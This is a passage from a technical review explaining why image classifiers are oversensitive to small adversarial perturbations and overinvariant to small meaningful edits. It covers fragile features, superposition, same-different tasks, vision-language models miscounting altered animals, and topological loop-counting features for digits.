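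Their theorem also covers the cases in between, where the search for a harmful perturbation is limited to *m* randomly chosen directions. The smallest perturbation that changes the answer is then about *r*√(*d*/*m*) in size. When *m* is 1% of *d*, this is only ten times the worst case. A small perturbation can therefore change the answer even if it is almost entirely random, provided that someone chooses the best combination of the available directions.

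The theorem requires the boundary between each pair of nearby classes to be nearly flat over the distances involved. Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four image networks, two of them for ImageNet photographs. Even when they allowed only a hundredth of the directions, the measured perturbations averaged between 1.04 and 1.10 times the predicted size. They did not test fully random noise this way, where *m* is 1 and the theorem is least precise. For that case they show one ImageNet photograph of a cauliflower, for which √*d* is about 400. The noise needed to change the network's answer to "artichoke" is plainly visible, while the worst-case perturbation is not.

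The flatness of a network's boundary does not indicate whether its answers are good. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of the field, notes that linear classifiers share this tolerance of random noise, and that the tolerance grows with the number of dimensions.

### Where the linear explanation falls short

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linear explanation directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they act as one linear function until some internal sum changes sign, and then as another. Their program finds every such switch along a straight line between two images. They report that a core assumption of the linear explanation fails on several networks. Networks trained to resist perturbations were also much closer to linear than ordinary ones, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed sensitivity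 on too much linearity.

This objection refutes the claim that networks are sensitive because they are exceptionally linear. It is weaker against the arithmetic, because a line can cross many linear pieces with nearly the same slope, and the small contributions still add up. The accurate predictions of Fawzi and colleagues suggest that the boundaries are flat enough for this to happen.

This arithmetic explains why chosen changes affect the score far more than random ones, but not why trained networks produce scores so close to the threshold. A shift of 0.96 changes the classification only if the score is within 0.96 of the threshold. Real differences between classes also add up over thousands of values, so they could separate the scores by much more than that. If a classifier's scores for cats and dogs typically differed by 20, a shift of 0.96 would rarely change its answer.

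Even untrained networks can react to small changes. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a single gradient step on the input can reverse the answer of a fully connected network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so its sensitivity comes from its structure and the number of inputs. Ordinary training doesn't reduce this sensitivity, although a network could learn to be less sensitive.

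### Features that predict the label but are easy to alter

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks are sensitive because they have learned patterns that really do predict the label. People don't notice these patterns or don't use them, and a small perturbation can reverse them.

The definitions use two classes, with labels *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and a feature *f* rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero, so *f*(*x*) tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when every image receives the allowed perturbation that lowers *y* · *f*(*x*) most. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust, or fragile.

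A feature can be excellent for classifying images and still be fragile. Suppose, for example, that every value in a CIFAR-10 photograph is on average 0.02 above mid-grey in one class and 0.02 below it in the other, and varies independently around that average with a standard deviation of 0.2. No single value tells the classes apart, and people would not notice the difference. But the average of all 3,072 values has a standard deviation of only 0.2/√3,072, or about 0.0036, so each class's mean is more than five standard deviations from mid-grey. A classifier that used this average would make almost no mistakes.

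Under the usual limit, a perturbation can move every value, and so the average, by 0.0314. That takes an average of +0.02 to about −0.011, three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero. The feature's usefulness by the definition above falls from 0.98 to −0.56. Random changes of the same size move the average by only about 0.0006. The feature is accurate because it combines thousands of weak clues, but the perturbation can alter all of them together, which makes it fragile. This is the same sum as in the linear explanation, but it comes with a reason why a network would learn such weights, which is that ordinary training rewards any useful feature, even a fragile one.

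Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain fragile features by changing the training data. In the relabelling experiment, they processed each training image as follows:

1. Take an image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network label the image "cat".
3. Store the perturbed image with the label "cat".

To a person, the resulting training set is full of obviously wrong labels. A new network trained only on these images still reached good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, although any dog labelled as a dog in its training set had received that label by chance.

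One version of the experiment chose the new classes at random, so the visible content of the pictures was almost unrelated to the labels. Another used a fixed scheme, for example labelling every dog a "cat". A network that learned to recognise visible dogs from this set would wrongly call dogs "cats" in the test. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) takes the success of the second version to mean that networks can learn fragile features even when the visible ones point to a different label.

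The companion experiment removed fragile features instead. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues started from an unrelated picture and altered it until an adversarially trained network computed nearly the same features for both. They then trained a new network on the altered pictures using ordinary training. It had good accuracy on normal test images and substantial accuracy when those images were adversarially perturbed. When they built the pictures from an ordinary network's features, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Since the training method was the same, the difference must come from the data. These are causal tests, although they change the data through another network's features rather than removing known patterns one at a time.

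The account also predicts that perturbations transfer between networks. If a collection of images contains fragile features, two networks trained on different halves of it can learn the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses those features affects both.

But not every harmful perturbation works this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls perturbations "adversarial bugs" if they cause errors without adding or removing any feature of the data. Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged this, citing work by Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that change a network's answer but teach nothing useful to a new network trained on them. The proof about random networks also supports this, since those networks have not learned any features from data. The relabelling experiment therefore shows that fragile features cause some of the excessive sensitivity, but not how much.

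### Features that interfere with one another

The third explanation concerns how a network stores features. Many researchers think of each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's possible outputs. If an image has a feature, the layer's output moves in that direction, and later layers detect the feature by measuring how far the output has moved.

A layer with two outputs might represent "has fur" by the direction (1, 0) and "has wheels" by the direction (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. A picture with wheels and no fur then produces the output (0.6, 0.8). To read the fur feature, we multiply this output by (1, 0), entry by entry, and add the results. This gives 0.6, a large value for a picture with no fur. This error is called interference, and it occurs because the two directions are not at right angles.

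A layer with two outputs could avoid the problem by representing two features as (1, 0) and (0, 1). With a third feature, at least two directions must overlap, because three directions cannot all be at right angles in two dimensions. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It works well for ordinary images because most features are absent from any one image, so few of them interfere at once, and the network can learn to ignore weak readings.

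A worst-case perturbation can activate many overlapping features together. Suppose the direction for "cat" has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 other features. Activating one of them at a strength of 0.2 adds 0.02 to the cat reading, so activating all 50 adds 1, as much as a real cat would. If the signs of these contributions were random, the total would typically be about 0.14. This is the same sum as in the linear explanation, taken over stored features instead of pixels.

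#### Tests in small artificial networks

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied tiny networks that compress 100 numbers into 20 and then try to reconstruct the original 100. Each of the 100 numbers is one feature, so the researchers know exactly which features exist. When features are rarely present, a network can store more than 20 of them in the 20 numbers, which is called superposition. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data that varied in how often features were present, and perturbed the inputs by 10% of their average length. The perturbations damaged reconstructions more in networks with more superposition, except that the damage dipped in the range where features pair up in opposite directions.

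Gorton and Lewis also ran the experiment in reverse, making networks more robust through adversarial training and then measuring superposition. This training reduced superposition at a given sparsity, and ordinary networks had about twice as much interference between features as adversarially trained ones. Both experiments are evidence of cause because each made a deliberate change, but the first has a weakness, since making features rarer alters the test inputs as well as the superposition. They acknowledge this and argue that the change in inputs should, if anything, make the sparse networks look more robust.

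Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, avoid the problem by changing the width of the network directly. In their artificial task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. They can therefore recalculate the correct label after every perturbation and exclude the perturbations that change it. This is seldom possible with photographs.

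When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts at each perturbation size produced no wrong answers. Perturbations succeeded once there were fewer dimensions than classes, and robust accuracy fell steadily as the number of classes per dimension rose. This is the clearest causal evidence for superposition, although a narrow network also has less capacity to compute the correct answer. When the researchers forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others, perturbations aimed at the other classes did not change the network's answers on that class's inputs.

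The perturbations also matched a formula based on the overlaps between classes, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). This is less impressive than it sounds, because these networks are linear, and the weights of a linear network determine the worst-case perturbation whether or not there is any superposition.

Stevinson and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starting points and varied how the inputs tended to occur together. When the inputs were independent, the networks were free to arrange their classes differently, and only 5% of perturbations transferred from one network to the other. When the inputs followed a pattern that forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, 98% transferred. In this setting, training on similar data is therefore not enough for transfer, because the data also have to push the networks towards the same arrangement.

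#### Tests in image networks

The evidence from realistic networks is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the class scores, then tested which other classes a perturbation affects. One perturbation that changed the network's answer from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered that for "horse", as expected from the overlaps between the class directions. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The last column is the correlation between the predicted and actual effects on the classes not directly involved.

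| Width of the narrow layer | Accuracy | Average overlap between classes | Correlation with the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Narrowing the layer is a real intervention, but the table describes the pattern of successful perturbations, not how easily they succeeded. The prediction is also poor where the network is most accurate. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network has hundreds of dimensions, enough to represent ten classes without overlap, yet it is extremely sensitive to small changes. Overlap between the final class directions therefore cannot be the main reason for this sensitivity, though overlap between features in earlier layers might be.

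Stevinson and colleagues partly answer this by showing that a wide layer can behave like a narrow one. As they strengthened weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small during training, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation with the prediction rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for this kind of sensitivity but not necessary.

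Gorton and Lewis examined versions of ResNet18, a standard network for ImageNet photographs, that were adversarially trained with different perturbation limits. No one can count the features of such a network directly, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's output from a small number of features. The autoencoder was more accurate for the more robust versions, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. The experiment varies robustness, so at most it shows that robust training changes how a network stores features. It doesn't show that superposition made the ordinary network sensitive, and a robust network's outputs may be easier to rebuild for some other reason.

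They also counted the active features in the last stage of the network. Unaltered photographs activated 126 on average, and photographs perturbed by a many-step search activated 351. This fits the idea that perturbations work by activating many interfering features, but it is only a correlation, and photographs perturbed by the one-step gradient-sign method activated just 128.

### Whether fragile features and superposition compete

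Fragile features and superposition can each cause excessive sensitivity without the other. The average-brightness feature in the made-up example would be fragile even if it had its own dimension in the network, because the perturbation changes the feature itself. In the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, every input is genuine evidence for its class, and the excessive sensitivity appears only when the network has too few dimensions.

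The accounts disagree about where fragility comes from. Ilyas and colleagues treat fragility as a property of a feature and the perturbations allowed. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with those that determine the label. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could explain the relabelling experiment too. On their view, a perturbation towards "cat" contains a mixture of useful features that interfere with one another, and a new network can learn from that mixture. They offer this as a theoretical possibility and did not test it.

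Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, combines the two explanations. He proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, so it has fewer features to store and less superposition. To test this, he used the same kind of small network as Gorton and Lewis but made 30 of the 100 features strong and 70 weak, with the weak ones standing in for fragile features. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels he tried, while ordinary networks dropped none at the two highest levels.

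The match is exact, but the experiment's design makes it easy to obtain. The strong features are thirty times as large as the weak ones, and the perturbation limit is 10% of the average length of the whole input. Given how the data are generated, that limit is at least 0.9, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. A perturbation can therefore erase or reverse any weak feature, and a network trained against such perturbations gains little by storing it. Elimadi also restricted the main experiments to levels of sparsity at which adversarial training consistently removes more features than ordinary training does. The result shows that robust training can reduce superposition in this way, but not that it does so in networks that process photographs.

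A decisive test would reduce superposition in a realistic image network while leaving the training images and the network's capacity unchanged. Sensitivity should fall sharply if it comes mainly from interference, but persist if it comes mainly from fragile features in the images, because the network should still learn them. Gorton and Lewis point out that there is no method yet for controlling superposition in real networks, so how much it contributes to the sensitivity is unknown.

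## Why networks miss small changes that do matter

Ordinary networks miss changes that alter the correct label, and Tramèr and colleagues found with their edited digits that robust training makes this excessive invariance worse. A common explanation is that training reinforces the use of any clue that lowers the loss. Once a network has found one clue that is enough to classify the training images, it can ignore the others, even if changing them would alter the correct label.

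### How one clue crowds out another

The usual loss for an image is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. At each training step, the push to raise the correct label's score is proportional to 1 − *p*.

Suppose there are three classes and either of two clues is enough to identify the class. An untrained network gives the correct label a probability *p* of about 1/3, so the push is about 0.67. If the network learns one clue quickly and *p* rises to 0.99, the push falls to 0.01. The weights that could detect the other clue now receive corrections about 67 times smaller than at the start, and training may end before the network has learned it.

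Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) created this situation in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* by adding a single pixel near the left edge of each MNIST training digit, at a position that indicated the digit's class. A ResNet learned to label every training image correctly. On test images without the pixel, it misclassified 73.8%, although the digits were just as readable. Guessing would give an error rate of 90%, so the network had learned something about the shapes of digits, but far less than it would have without the extra pixel.

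In another version, each class had its own background texture during training, but the test digits had random textures. The error rate was 87.8%, almost as high as that of a network that uses only the texture. Such a network gives the same answer for a 3 and an 8 on the same background, which is excessive invariance.

### Different pictures with identical scores

Jacobsen and colleagues also wanted to know what networks ignore in normal images. This is hard to find out because most networks discard information at every layer. The researchers therefore built an invertible network, which turns the *d* values of an image into *d* outputs and can run backwards to recover the image exactly. For ImageNet, 1,000 of the outputs are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the others. The network's error rate was 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for ResNet18 and 24.7% for the larger ResNet50.

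The test combines two photographs, A and B:

1. Run A through the network and keep its class scores.
2. Run B through the network and keep all the other outputs.
3. Join the two sets of outputs and run the network backwards to produce a new image.

The new image looks like B, but the network gives it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as A. The researchers could combine almost any visible content with any set of scores this way. To check that the invertible design was not the cause, they searched for images that an ordinary ResNet152 scored nearly the same as a different picture, and found the same failure.

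These new images differ from A in almost everything that people can see, so they are not small perturbations of it. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that each can count as an error of excessive invariance when compared with A, or of excessive sensitivity when compared with B. The experiment shows that the class scores depend on very little of a picture's visible content, but it doesn't measure how often a network misses a small edit.

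An artificial task makes the problem easier to see, because the correct label is defined by geometry. Each input is a point with 100 coordinates, lying on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10, and the network must predict which. An invertible network did this with 100% accuracy, yet researchers could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction.

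A network can be this accurate while ignoring most of the coordinates. The squares of all 100 coordinates add up to 1 on the inner sphere and 100 on the outer one. For a typical point, the squares of any 40 coordinates add up to about 0.4 on the inner sphere and 40 on the outer one, so a network could tell the spheres apart almost perfectly from those 40 alone. But if a point is moved from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the other 60 coordinates, the network will still classify it as inner. Jacobsen and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks ignored up to 60% of the relevant coordinates in a task of this kind and were still almost perfect in tests.

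### Making a network use the clues it ignores

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard loss and explain why in terms of mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An invertible network loses no information, so

*I*(label; image) = *I*(label; ignored outputs) + *I*(label; scores | ignored outputs).

The last term is the information that the scores add when the ignored outputs are already known. Ordinary training makes the scores informative about the label, but it doesn't stop the ignored outputs from containing the same information. In one test, a new classifier that used only the ignored outputs was more accurate than the original, so those outputs contained information about the label that was easy to extract.

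The left side of the equation depends only on the data. Reducing the label information in the ignored outputs therefore increases the last term, so the scores must carry information that is available nowhere else. To reduce the label information in the ignored outputs, the researchers trained a second classifier to predict the label from them, and trained the main network to make that classifier fail while keeping its own scores accurate.

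On MNIST, swapping the ignored outputs between two digits then changed only the digits' style and no longer their class. The method also helped with the planted clues, reducing the same invertible network's error rate from 57.1% to 34.7% on images without the planted pixel and from 73.7% to 60.0% on images with random textures. These error rates are still high for such simple images. The paper's larger reported improvements are relative to the ResNet. The proof assumes that training has removed all label information from the ignored outputs, and that altering the images doesn't put any back.

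### A pattern and a code that give the same answer

A planted pixel is a much simpler clue than the shape of a digit. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, compared two clues that were equally reliable and equally large. Their images have 30 by 30 black or white pixels and show one or both of these clues, each made of 27 pixels:

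| Class | Pattern of scattered pixels | Code of three symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spread evenly | One plus, two crosses |
| 2 | Concentrated in the centre | Two pluses, one cross |
| 3 | Concentrated in the corner | Three pluses |

Each symbol has nine pixels and appears at a random position. Replacing a cross with a plus therefore alters at most 18 of the 900 pixels but changes the class that the code indicates.

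Wolnitza and Dellen trained separate networks on images with both clues, with only the symbols, or with only the pattern. The table gives the accuracy of networks with one layer of 100 units between input and output. Guessing would give about 33%.

| Training images | Test: both clues | Test: symbols only | Test: pattern only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clues | 97.5% | 33.3% | 96.2% |
| Symbols only | 67.9% | 100% | 38.7% |
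| Pattern only | 79.2% | 33.5% | 99.3% |

The network trained on both clues learned the pattern but could only guess from the symbols. A network trained on the symbols alone made no errors, so the symbols were not too difficult to learn.

Removing one clue also removes half of the marked pixels, which could confuse a network for other reasons. Another test avoids this problem by keeping both clues but giving 23% of the test images a pattern from the wrong class. The code determined the correct label, and the network trained on both clues was about 76% accurate. This nearly matches the 77% of images with the right pattern, so the network was following the pattern and ignoring the code.

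When 23% of the training images also had the wrong pattern, the networks learned to use both the symbols and the patterns. A network with only ten units in the middle layer then scored 73.3% on symbols alone and 81.2% on patterns alone. This fits how the loss is calculated, because an unreliable pattern leaves errors that the network can correct only by using the symbols.

The title's claim about abstraction is harder to assess. Wolnitza and Dellen define the more complex clue as the one that takes the network more training steps to learn, so the result may only mean that networks prefer whatever they learn first. Their networks also have a separate weight for each pixel, so they must learn to recognise a plus separately at every position. Convolutional networks have less difficulty with this because they apply the same filters across the whole picture. The main result held for networks with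 up to ten layers, but none of them were convolutional.

### When the label depends on a relation

Some labels depend on how parts of an image relate to each other. In a same-different task, an image shows two shapes, and the correct label is "same" if they match. Slightly altering one of two matching shapes changes the correct label to "different". Recognising either shape alone doesn't help, because any shape can appear in both classes.

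Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, trained nine convolutional networks on each of 23 visual problems made from simple closed curves. Some problems were about position, such as whether the largest of three shapes lies between the other two, and others were about sameness. Even the best network for each sameness problem did worse than the best networks for the position problems. In one problem, the two shapes must be mirror images, and no network did significantly better than chance after a million training examples. People in an earlier study learned the same rule from about six examples on average.

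The 23 problems use different drawings, so some may be harder for reasons unrelated to the rule. Ricci and colleagues therefore made a new set of images for asking both whether the items are the same and whether they are arranged horizontally or vertically. In the basic version, each image is 60 by 60 pixels and contains two items, which are 4 by 4 grids of black and white pixels. Changing one of the 3,600 pixels can change the correct answer from "same" to "different".

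The networks quickly approached 100% accuracy on the arrangement question in every version. On the sameness question, more than half of the ten training attempts stayed at chance when the images were wider than 60 pixels, despite 20 million training images. In the attempts that succeeded, average accuracy over training fell from about 95% to 80% as the images became larger or contained more items. Making the items larger had little effect.

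Ricci and colleagues think the networks compare items by subtraction. A filter can give positive weights to one region and negative weights to another, so that two identical items cancel out. But each filter works for only one relative position of the items, and doubling the width of the image roughly quadruples the number of relative positions. This would explain why larger images make the task harder for the networks and larger items don't. If they are right, the networks learn separate comparisons for particular positions rather than a general rule.

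The experiment doesn't test one-pixel changes separately. If the items are random patterns, two of them differ in about eight of their sixteen pixels. A network that stays at chance misses even these larger differences.

#### Tests on new shapes

Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023), in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, tested whether networks can apply the same/different relation to shapes they have not seen. They retrained AlexNet and ResNet-50, both pretrained on ImageNet, on 20,000 images made from 20 rounded, irregular outlines. Half of the images showed the same outline twice and half showed two different ones, at random positions and sizes.

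| Network, with all weights retrained | Familiar outlines, new images | New outlines of the same kind | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 82.2% | 58% | 50% |
| ResNet-50 | 56.0% | 45% | 50% |

AlexNet answered "same" for every pair of rectangles. The tests on new shapes had only 60 images each, so 58% means about 35 correct answers, and guessing would do at least as well about one time in eight. When Baker and colleagues retrained only AlexNet's last layer, it reached 54.4% even on familiar outlines, which suggests that training on photographs had not already taught it to detect sameness. (Their abstract attaches the figure of 82.2% to this restricted retraining, but the results section gives it for the full version.)

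Twenty outlines can form only 210 different pairs, counting the 20 matching ones, so AlexNet could have reached 82.2% by learning which local features tend to occur together in those pairs. Six students who saw 150 of the training images, for half a second each, reached about 90% and did not do significantly worse on the new outlines or the rectangles. The group was small and all of its members worked in the laboratory, but they learned from less than 1% as many images as AlexNet did.

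Baker and colleagues found similar problems with two other relations. In the first task, the label depended on whether a red dot was inside or outside a closed outline, so moving the dot slightly across the line changed the label. ResNet-50 reached 99.8% accuracy on images like those in training, but follow-up tests indicated that the networks were not using enclosure itself. In the second task, the networks learned to compare how many sides two polygons had when each had three to five, but they performed at chance on polygons with six to ten.

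#### Evidence that networks can learn the relation

Other researchers have successfully trained networks on the problems that the networks of Ricci and colleagues failed on. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* describes work from 2019 in which several ResNets and a network inspired by the brain's visual system exceeded 95% accuracy on four of the 23 problems, including the one with mirror images. These networks were first trained on ImageNet and then on 400,000 images for the task. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* notes that people have cited the earlier failures as evidence that networks without feedback connections cannot learn same-different relations. The later successes refute that claim if "learn" means scoring well on new images of the same kind.

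Networks that learn to judge whether shapes in an image are the same or different may not have learned a general rule. Puebla and Bowers (2022) trained networks on one family of same-different images and tested them on families that looked substantially different but followed the same relation. Accuracy fell significantly, even for large ResNets, according to the summary in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025). The 2025 paper nevertheless argues that convolutional networks can acquire the relation through meta-learning, which trains a network on many related tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. If so, the failure is due at least partly to the usual way of training, not only to the design of the networks.

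The task also becomes much easier when the network doesn't have to find and separate the shapes itself. *SpatialSim* describes work by Kim and colleagues in which a network had less difficulty when it received each shape as a separate input. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* describes another approach, in which researchers used the Fourier transform to convert each image into a list of the strengths of its repeating patterns. Two copies of a shape leave a clear trace in that list, and a network that received it could solve many of the sameness problems after only 20 training images. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in computing a suitable feature from the pixels.

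### Altered animals, logos and flags

The networks in these experiments are small by current standards. Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, also miss small changes to familiar things, even though they are far larger and learn from enormous collections of images and text.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of well-known subjects, for example by adding a leg to an animal, a stripe to a logo or a row to a chessboard. They then asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, neutral questions such as how many legs the animal had. The models were correct on every unaltered picture in a preliminary check. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the familiar version. Their accuracy was 2.12% on animals with an extra leg.

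The overall average includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which the models scored about 51%, no better than guessing. Without these questions, the average is about 11%. Some of the pictures are also difficult for people under time limits, whose accuracy ranged from about 45% to 96%. But people could count animal legs almost perfectly after two seconds.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test with clearer pictures and newer models. It contains 554 pairs of generated images that differ in the number of one visible part, such as a rabbit's ears. Each question offers four possible answers.

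| | Unaltered images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

Two models with publicly available weights, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, scored highest on altered images, at 64.6% and 62.1%. When models were wrong about altered images, 77% of their answers gave the usual number. Models gave the usual number 64–67% of the time when the researchers had removed parts, such as one of an animal's four legs, compared with 22–36% when the researchers had added parts.

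The human figures are majority votes of 25 people for each image, so a typical individual would probably score somewhat lower. The models averaged higher than in the test by Vo and colleagues, but the difference doesn't measure progress, because the questions are different and guessing among four options already gives 25%. Alzahrani and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning in the main test, but switching it on for four of the open models raised accuracy on altered images by only 3.8 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 is also not its developer's strongest current model.

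Showing the original and altered images side by side improves some models' accuracy, but it can remain low. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered 26.7% of counting questions correctly this way, 11.6 percentage points more than with the altered image alone. Its accuracy with both images varied widely by subject, reaching 86.3% on industrial images. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 9.0 points on counting but lost 8.1 on questions about whether something was present.

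### Where the extra leg gets lost

In many vision-language models, an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model uses these numbers and the question to produce an answer. A detail can be lost in either part. *Eyes Wide Shut?*, by Tong and colleagues, covers failures in the encoder, where two visibly different images are represented almost alike. If the two representations were identical, this would be a feature collision. A language model that receives nearly the same numbers for a four-legged and a five-legged dog is very unlikely to count the legs correctly in both cases.

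Vo and colleagues found that the encoder was not the main problem with extra legs, at least in one small model, LLaVA-OneVision-S. They trained a separate linear classifier on the numbers the model computes at each of several stages to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals. They did the same for drawings of four or five rectangles.

| Stage | Four or five legs | Four or five rectangles |
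|---|---|---|
| Output of the image encoder | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| After conversion for the language model | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| Last layer of the language model | 89.1% | 100% |
| The model's own answer | 49.7% | 65.5% |

The last layer still contains information about the fifth leg, since a trained linear classifier could not have reached 89.1% without it, but the model answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. The comparison somewhat favours the linear classifiers, because they were trained on 5,598 pictures for exactly this choice, while the model had to answer an open question. The model also counts rectangles poorly, so prior knowledge about animals is not its only difficulty.

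Alzahrani and colleagues found signs of the same problem in newer models. They measured attention, the weight a model gives each part of the picture when computing its answer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the altered parts received 35.2% more attention when the answer was correct than when it was wrong. Artificially increasing attention to the altered parts raised the average accuracy of 14 models by 3.3 points. This is evidence that attention affects accuracy, because the researchers changed it directly. But the gain is small, even though they chose the best of twelve settings for each model.

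Recognising the subject seems to trigger the usual answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the name in the question was not the trigger. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Vo and colleagues got a larger effect by removing or changing the background (for the animals, by cutting them out of the scene), which raised average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14%.

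Memorised facts cannot explain all of these errors. Vo and colleagues also drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. The models had never seen these grids, yet they counted the marks in the exceptional cell correctly only 22.44% of the time, and 56% of their wrong answers fitted the surrounding pattern. As with the scattered pixels of Wolnitza and Dellen, the models relied on an easy clue that is usually right instead of the detail that decided the answer.

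Training on the relevant detail appears to help. Models trained explicitly on counting averaged 36.02% in the test by Vo and colleagues, about twice the score of the five general models. The two groups also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

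## When rules over abstract features can separate similar images

Because a rule derives the label from features alone, it can tell two similar images apart only if at least one feature differs between them. It reliably ignores noise only if the noise leaves the deciding features unchanged. These two requirements are hard to meet together when the images are very close.

### Feature collisions

Write φ(*x*) for the list of feature values of an image *x*. A rule *g* turns this list into a label, *g*(φ(*x*)). If two different images have identical lists, that is a feature collision. For any set of images, the following holds:

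A rule can label every image in the set correctly if and only if images with identical feature values always have the same correct label.

To prove the first half, suppose *x* and *x*′ have identical features but different correct labels. Since φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′), every rule gives both images the same label, which is wrong for at least one of them. For the second half, suppose no such pair exists. If we group the images by their feature values, all the images in a group have the same correct label, so a table that lists this label for each group is a rule that makes no errors.

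If the features are predicates, each line of the table is an AND, such as "two loops and no open end", and an OR joins the lines that lead to the same label. *K* predicates can divide the images into at most 2^*K* groups, one for each combination of values. A rule for all ten digits needs at least ten groups, and therefore at least four predicates, because three give only eight groups.

The condition is easy to meet in a useless way. Total brightness, recorded to many decimal places, differs for nearly every image. A table based on it could label every training image correctly, but it would have about one line per image and would not help label new ones. The condition is informative only when the features are few and coarse enough that many images share each line.

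### Counting loops in digits

A 3 has no closed loops and an 8 has two, so a rule that uses only the number of loops can separate them. The same rule cannot separate a 3 from a 5, which also has no loops, so it is excessively invariant to the 20-pixel edit that turns a 3 into a 5.

In *The Ring of Algebraic Functions on Persistence Bar Codes*, Adcock, Carlsson and Carlsson (2013) note that three of the ten digits never have loops, three always have one, one has two, and the other three vary with the writer's style. A rule that uses only the number of loops (zero, one or two) can return at most three different digits, so its accuracy is at most 30% if all ten digits are equally common.

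They therefore add information about position. Their program turns every pixel black or white, adds the white pixels to an empty picture one column at a time, and records when separate pieces and loops appear. In a left-to-right sweep of a typical 3, three pieces appear (the upper tip, the lower tip and the point in the middle) and join up further to the right. A typical 5 produces only two, the upright stroke at the top left and the tail at the bottom, so the predicate "three separate pieces at some stage" distinguishes the two digits.

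Sweeping from top to bottom separates a 6 from a 9, because the loop appears later in the 6. Adcock and colleagues used sweeps in four directions and summarised each with eight numbers, four for pieces and four for loops, for 32 features in total. They then used a standard learning method to train a classifier on these features. Garin and Tauzin (2019), in *A Topological "Reading" Lesson*, used a wider range of such features and classified MNIST digits about as accurately as with pixel values, using a fifth as many numbers.

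### One pixel can change the count

To count loops, a program makes each pixel white or black by comparing its brightness with a threshold, then counts the black regions enclosed by white pixels. The smallest loop has eight white pixels around one black pixel. If the white pixel directly above the centre turns black, the centre joins the background and the count falls from one to zero.

An abstract feature can be as oversensitive as a network. If the threshold is 0.5 and the pixel has a brightness of 0.51, darkening it by 0.02 opens the loop. This change has size 0.02 under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2, and anyone would still read the digit as an 8, but the rule no longer detects two loops.

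A dark speck inside a thick stroke causes the opposite error by adding a loop. *Topological descriptors for 3D surface analysis* (2016) points out that a plain count does not distinguish small holes from large ones, so it cannot separate noise from the real shape. One remedy, which removes specks but doesn't close gaps, is to ignore tiny regions. Khilar (2026) does this in *PFlow-T*, discarding regions of fewer than three pixels when counting the loops in computer-generated digits.

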